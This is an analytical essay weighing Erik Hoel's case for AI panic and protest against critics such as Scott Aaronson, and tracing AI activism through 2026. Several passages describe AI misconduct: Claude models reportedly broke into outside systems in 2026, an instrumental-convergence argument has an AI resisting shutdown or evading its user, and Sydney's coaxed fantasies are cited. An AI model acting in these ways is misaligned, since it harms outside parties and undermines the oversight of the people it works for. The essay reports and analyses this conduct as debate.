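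This is a better argument than Hoel's own treatment of the worst cases, whose details he says "didn't matter". People may have reason to worry without knowing the details, but the details matter a great deal to whether his remedy can work, because politics is slow and untidy and can succeed only if the danger leaves time for second attempts.

Hoel had the same problem on EconTalk when he brought up laboratory leaks. He found it remarkable that leaks do not happen all the time, given how many laboratories work with viruses, and he counted this as another "middling job" that had been good enough. He also said that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory, though he granted that nobody knows for certain. If he is right about that, a middling job failed to prevent a pandemic. A virus is also more like the AI he imagines than a bomb or a coal plant is, because it copies itself once it escapes.

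Hoel also made a more modest claim to Roberts, and it stands up better. He called climate change "the best analogy" because people who disagree about how much warming to expect can still agree that the public should have some say over pollution. Similarly, people can want a say over AI without agreeing on the odds of disaster. Roberts, however, thought the political system was bad at responding to existential threats and likely to get worse, partly because people would find it harder to tell humans from machines.

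### Extinct human species

Hoel writes of the other human species that we "almost certainly killed them" and dismisses the scientific disagreement as "academic quibbling". He mentions a minority view that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* fought over territory for 100,000 years. By the time of the interview, he called extermination merely "probable". His argument requires only that *Homo sapiens* caused the extinctions, whether by killing the other species or by outcompeting them. He never considers in the essay that they might have died out for unrelated reasons.

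Hoel is also unsure what gave *Homo sapiens* the edge. In the essay, he says it could have been slightly greater intelligence or some cultural practice that helped in war. He told Roberts that the other human species were probably "either as intelligent as us or quite close". If they were just as intelligent, their extinction is no evidence for the lesson he wants to apply to AI, that the more intelligent species wins.

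It is also unclear why a machine would compete with anyone. Early humans needed the same food and land, and evolution had given them all a drive to survive. A chatbot doesn't automatically have that drive, and Hoel told Roberts that Sydney had no goals beyond those set by its prompt.

Hoel needs a separate argument to explain why such a system would become a rival, and he traces it to Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT. Suppose someone tells a very intelligent AI to carry a box across a room. It will fail if anyone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It will also fail if its user gives it another task, so it has a reason to get away from the user. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. The argument assumes an AI that is "hell bent" on its task, but developers may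 be able to build systems that give up a task when asked. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 show that a system can pursue an assignment recklessly, though that is less extreme than fleeing from its user.

None of this depends on Neanderthals, and evolution is more useful to Hoel in his answer to the objection that language models only predict text. He told Roberts that natural selection optimised humans for spreading their genes, yet nobody concludes that this is all they can do. People can do many other things, some of them dangerous, and training on text might likewise produce abilities that nobody aimed for. The comparison is sound as far as it goes, because it concerns how optimisation works and doesn't require evolved and built minds to be rivals.

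In the essay's most vivid version of the argument, a tribe of Neanderthals welcomes *Homo sapiens* to its fire and looks forward to advances in hunting. Roberts said the story made the hair on the back of his neck stand up and left him more open to the analytical arguments. But the Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens* and could not inspect them or decide how clever they would be. People can do at least some of this with AI, and Hoel's whole programme of regulation relies on it.

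Late in the interview he made a comparison that doesn't depend on rivalry. He had recently found an injured rabbit outside his door and called an animal rescue service, then eaten a pizza with pork on it. People may be fond of the wildlife next door, he said, but they will build a parking lot over it and the animals will "never know why". Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025) restates the comparison with wild deer, which people treat "not necessarily with malice but without much regard" for each animal.

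This comparison is better than the one with the Neanderthals, because indifference is enough to cause the harm. It still assumes an AI with its own plans and the power to carry them out. It also suggests an outcome other than extinction, since plenty of wildlife survives next to people, in whatever space they leave it. Hoel seemed to accept this when he said that even if nothing went wrong, life beside much cleverer entities might be "a minimization of human beings".

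Roberts also raised the view that AI is "the next level of us", so the end of our species would matter no more than the end of the nine other human species. Hoel replied that such opinions were harmless fun only while there was no risk of them coming true. When the Neanderthals disappeared, there were still people around to experience the world. If Hoel is right to doubt that language models are conscious, there might be nobody left to experience it after us.

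## Whether panic and protest work

Hoel wants governments to restrain AI companies, and he expects them to act only under pressure from a frightened public. People "simply cannot address a species-level concern without getting worked up about it", he writes, so the movement's first job is to spread awareness. He thinks campaigners had been far too polite, and he compares their approach to asking Exxon nicely to stop drilling for oil. He wants lobbying, outrage and soup-throwing protests to follow, and thinks plans can wait until the technology is clearer.

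The panic Hoel recommends is partly tactical. He wants campaigners to imagine the worst while "occasionally admitting" that they can pursue a realistic political programme. A week later, he proposed making companies legally responsible for whatever their models produce, which would make error-prone chatbots much less profitable. He suggested that a rich sympathiser such as Elon Musk could take a test case to the US Supreme Court, where Justice Neil Gorsuch had just suggested that AI-written text falls outside Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Hoel also thought campaigners would do better to lobby for AI systems that can read websites but not write to them. None of these proposals requires disruptive protest. He defends the outrage on the grounds that companies fear public blame and will change their behaviour to avoid it.

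### The petition to unplug Bing

The Change.org petition that Hoel signed asked Microsoft to switch off Bing Chat as a precedent. It argued that if Microsoft refused, it was "increasingly unlikely that any AI will ever be turned off for any reason". Eneasz posted the petition on LessWrong as "Petition—Unplug The Evil AI Right Now", but conceded that such petitions "almost certainly won't change anything". Other users objected that Sydney posed no immediate danger and that the people they most needed to persuade would see the petition as a false alarm. At least one signer withdrew their signature.

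Musk made the same demand on Twitter, where he called the chatbot "clearly not safe yet", as Hein reports in *Notable Figures Call for Microsoft to Take Action on Bing's AI ChatGPT*. A rival petition, *#FreeSydney* (2023), appeared the same day as the one to unplug Bing. It asked Microsoft to preserve a version of the Sydney character for the sake of internet history, and it collected 1,661 signatures. Two days after the petitions appeared, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, but it kept the chatbot running.

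Hoel still claimed a success. In his follow-up he wrote that activism "already has" worked, because OpenAI had published a statement about safety on Thursday of the previous week, 16 February. That was the day his essay came out and one day after the petition, too soon for either to have had much effect. Bad press may well have sped up the statement. *AI #1* similarly attributes Microsoft's limits to a "torrent of bad publicity". But that publicity came from journalists and from users sharing screenshots, and hardly any of it came from organised protest.

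MoveOn's *Congress*, an email from the American progressive campaign group, told supporters that the chatbot Sydney had confessed to fantasies of engineering a virus and stealing nuclear codes, and it urged Congress to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. This is the kind of lobbying Hoel had in mind. The demand is sensible whatever Sydney said, but the fantasies are shaky evidence for it because a reporter had coaxed them out of the chatbot.

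### Sentience as a source of outrage

Hoel's appeal to doubts about Sydney's sentience depends on multiplying a small probability by a large number of copies. He imagines a thousand copies a minute, which is 1.44 million a day. If there is a 1% chance that such copies are conscious, the expected number of conscious beings that Microsoft creates and destroys is 14,400 a day. Readers can find this troubling without believing that Sydney is conscious, as long as they put the chance above zero.

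By late 2025 Hoel himself put it at zero. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that no acceptable scientific theory of consciousness could count today's language models as conscious. An acceptable theory, for him, is falsifiable, so that an experiment could prove it wrong, and non-trivial, so that it does more than restate the results of the experiment. Hoel, in *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, explains the argument for general readers:

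1. Researchers test a theory by comparing two things: what it predicts from a system's inner workings, and what the system says or does.
2. For any language model there could in principle be a very different system that gives exactly the same replies, such as a gigantic table that lists a reply to every possible input.
3. Suppose a theory counts the model as conscious and the table as unconscious. The table's replies are just as good as evidence as the model's, so they contradict the theory.
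4. Suppose instead that the theory counts both as conscious because their replies match. Then it is only a theory about what appears in the chat window, and no experiment can test it.

This argument doesn't apply to people, because they learn from every experience, so a fixed table could not replace them for long. A language model doesn't learn during a conversation, and has to process the whole exchange again before each reply. Hoel therefore suspects that consciousness is related to continual learning. He leaves open the possibility that some other kind of AI could be conscious.

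He insists that this is a proof, not an estimate of probability. jacktlab replies in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* that the proof has to assume two major approaches to consciousness are false. These are illusionism, which holds that conscious experience as people usually conceive of it is an illusion, and interactionist dualism, which holds that a non-physical mind affects the body. If this objection is right, anyone who gives those approaches some credence can't completely rule out LLM consciousness, and Hoel's old question about 1% still applies.

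If Hoel is right, though, he has removed one of his own sources of outrage, and a campaigner who accepts the paper could not honestly use sentience as an argument against a chatbot like Sydney. The argument from danger is unaffected. Even in 2023, the passage on sentience was there mainly to make people angry, judging by what Hoel wrote a week after the essay. He called consciousness "irrelevant to concerns over AI safety" and cited an earlier paper with Johannes Kleiner that already contained the idea of swapping one system for another with the same behaviour.

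Hoel also seems to think less of the models than he once did. In the 2023 essay he claimed that "AGI is here". He now writes that the models "remain pale shadows of real human intellectual work", and he suspects that this is because they lack consciousness.

### The case for holding fire

Within a week of Hoel's essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Should GPT exist?* for the opposite response. He was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, so he had a stake in the debate. He was answering the many people who had told him that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were gambling with humanity's future, and did not name Hoel. He admitted that his main reaction to Sydney was fascination.

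Aaronson's biggest practical worry was that if campaigners call every sulky reply a "dangerous alignment failure" and demand the model's removal, the public will soon dismiss AI safety and won't listen when something serious happens. He wanted to reserve the phrase for cases in which an AI harms a real person or helps someone commit fraud or spread propaganda. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and as far as he knew it had killed none of them. He suggested that wonder should outweigh fear until the harm reached, say, 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters.

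One LessWrong user who discussed the petition answered this. Suppose companies release a series of systems, each slightly riskier than the last. If the risk grows slowly, the disaster will probably come from a system whose own risk still looked small. Twenty releases with a 2% risk each would add up to a 33% chance of at least one disaster, though none would have seemed worth a panic. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that Sydney's own risk was anywhere near 2%, but they show why judging each release separately can go wrong.

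Three years of warnings have not visibly worn out the public's patience either. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in its latest survey that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% in 2023. It is hard to know whether early alarms contributed to this increase or people simply encountered more AI.

Waiting for real harm is reasonable if people can still respond after the first serious accident. Aaronson wrote a few weeks later, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, that one major tragedy might be enough to persuade him to support a pause. Hoel fears an accident that nobody survives, in which case the evidence would come too late. So far, smaller harms have come first, including the break-ins by AI models in 2026, and this counts in favour of Aaronson's approach.

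Aaronson's historical example is more damaging to Hoel. In the 1970s and 1980s, activists fought nuclear power, certain they were saving the world. By Aaronson's account, they burdened it with bureaucracy and drove up its cost, which kept countries burning fossil fuels and helped cause climate change. Hoel wants "a hefty roll of red tape" for AI and expects regulation to make it more expensive. His model activist is someone who feared climate change in 1970. If Aaronson is right, some of the most committed environmental activists of that period made climate change worse because they had no good plan for replacing what they opposed.

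Hoel could reply that slowing AI has no obvious equivalent of burning coal. People would go on doing the work themselves, and they would lose whatever the missing AI would have discovered or cured. That loss could be large, but it is unlikely to threaten the species. Aaronson also doesn't estimate how much of nuclear power's decline was due to protest, and he half-jokes that the story may have another twist if global warming turns out to prevent an ice age.

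The two men differ most over who should decide. Aaronson admits he might accept a 2% chance of catastrophe for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He also asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press or electricity. Hoel replies in a follow-up that electricity has no intelligence or goals of its own, so it was never a potential rival. Even if a 2% risk is worth taking, Aaronson would be taking it with everyone else's lives, which is what Hoel objects to.

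Some readers who shared Hoel's fear disliked his methods. The former federal regulator who preferred controls to throwing paint pointed to a risk management framework that NIST, the American standards agency, had just released, and called for separation of duties, so that no one person controls every step of a risky process. Hoel can say that companies adopt such controls faster under pressure, but the comment shows that there were plans to campaign for. Another reader wrote, "You had me at 'AI is evil,' but you lost me at 'activism.'" This reader complained of "activism fatigue syndrome" after years of soup-throwing and tweeting, and thought the problem too serious for "society's tantrum-throwers". One reader is weak evidence, but the call for activism put off someone who already agreed with Hoel about the danger.

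Zvi Mowshowitz, who was at least as worried as Hoel, doubted Hoel's remedy would work. He expected the regulations governments passed to miss the real issues, and he knew of no viable plan. He hoped investors would punish companies for releasing untested systems, and he urged people not to work on making AI more capable. Hoel's proposal on liability would help to punish those companies, since lawsuits cost shareholders money. Hoel's answer to the worry about bad laws is weaker, because a frightened public can demand action without being able to tell a useful law from a useless one.

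### Unpopular protesters and popular causes

Hoel advises throwing soup at company offices instead of a van Gogh. This should lose the movement less sympathy, because few people are attached to company offices. It should also attract less attention, since the van Gogh protest made headlines around the world largely because people love the painting.

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, a consultant to the protest research group Social Change Lab, describes two sides of the radical flank effect: radicals can raise an issue's profile so that "all boats rise", or they can taint the whole movement, particularly by using violence. Her example of the first is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the blockades, and even the group declared them a failure. Social Change Lab still credits them with making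 home insulation a much more prominent issue, after which moderate groups won real policy changes.

The case shows that a cause can advance while the public dislikes its protesters, so their unpopularity in polls is not enough to judge whether they are helping. The blockades may not have caused the change, though, because British energy bills were rising steeply at the time, which would have made insulation more popular anyway.

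Insulate Britain also had a plan, stated in its name, that moderates could take up as soon as people were paying attention. Rogers thinks the climate movement holds together because its many factions agree on one goal, to slow and reverse warming. The people angry about AI, who include Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear extinction, share no such goal. This counts against Hoel's advice to panic first and plan later, because attention fades and somebody needs a proposal ready before it does.

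Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer quoted in the same article, opposes a mass movement altogether. He thinks it would tie reasonable organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters" and lead to misguided proposals. Organisations do seem to fear that association. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement in 2025, but soon parted ways with him when it emerged that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.

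### What AI protest has achieved

The first big campaign after Sydney was an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. Over a thousand people signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Aaronson asked the signers why they had chosen six months, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. The leading companies did not pause, but the letter inspired the name of PauseAI, a protest group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands that May (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Hoel's essay was about Microsoft's Bing, but there is no sign that it influenced the protest. Transformer did quote his passage about climate activism in a November 2025 article on whether AI safety needed a mass movement.

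PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Two of them, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, wanted civil disobedience, and Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch, says she threw them out. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which wants the government to shut down OpenAI and ban AGI permanently, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes Reichstadter's background in climate activism and his two-week hunger strike in 2022.

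In 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Michaël Trazzi spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi had been frustrated by a small, brief PauseAI protest and wanted something harder to ignore. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) counts coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News among the results, along with support from DeepMind employees. He is judging his own protest, and these are gains in attention, since neither company stopped its work.

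Campaigners have since found other ways to get attention. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. One video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. Celebrities help too. Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon signed an October 2025 call to ban research that could lead to superintelligence, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Hoel says the first goal is awareness, and these methods reach far more people than a few protesters throwing soup.

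### Violence

Hoel wrote in his footnote that violence "never works in service of a movement", and a week later he said that reading his essay as a call for terrorism was a non sequitur. He clearly doesn't intend to encourage violence, but a movement that spreads panic may not be able to control what panicked people do.

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people there. He had allegedly assaulted another leader of Stop AI during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. Techdirt found earlier statements in which Kirchner justified almost any action on the grounds that OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's house and then attacked the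 glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, writing in one that it was "time to actually act". He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks blaming peaceful groups would be wrong. He points out that the Luddites turned to violence after others ignored their concerns. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argues that organised protest gives people "something other than violence to do". There are too few cases to tell whether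 protest groups produce more attackers than they restrain. But Weiss-Blatt's point applies to Hoel's essay, in which he warns that Altman's mistakes could kill "you and everyone you know" and rejects violence only in a footnote.

The attack did hurt the movement in the short run, as Hoel would have predicted. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and she ended up answering questions about the firebombing.

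### Politics without panic

Before 2025 most of the movement's gains came from insiders' quiet persuasion rather than protest. Transformer credits insiders with transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order, a British institute that tests AI models, and safety requirements in the EU's AI Act. Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. In August 2025 the industry's allies launched a network of campaign groups with over $100 million. The insiders had not built the public support that might have protected their gains.

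That support has grown since, often for reasons more immediate than extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that protesters rallied outside Anthropic's offices in March 2026, and describes AI-generated coverage of the rally that featured a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun describes a populist anger at AI, expressed mostly through protests and votes against data centres. It has also turned violent, with shots fired at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre.

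In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026), AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Still, the AI industry's campaign groups did badly, pro-safety groups did well, and strong legislation became much more likely, although it would need Trump's signature. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026).

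None of these is a species-level threat. They fit a prediction in Hoel's follow-up better than his call for panic. He expected the public to support regulation because every benefit of AI would come with some nuisance. His example was a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions after people flooded it with machine-written stories.
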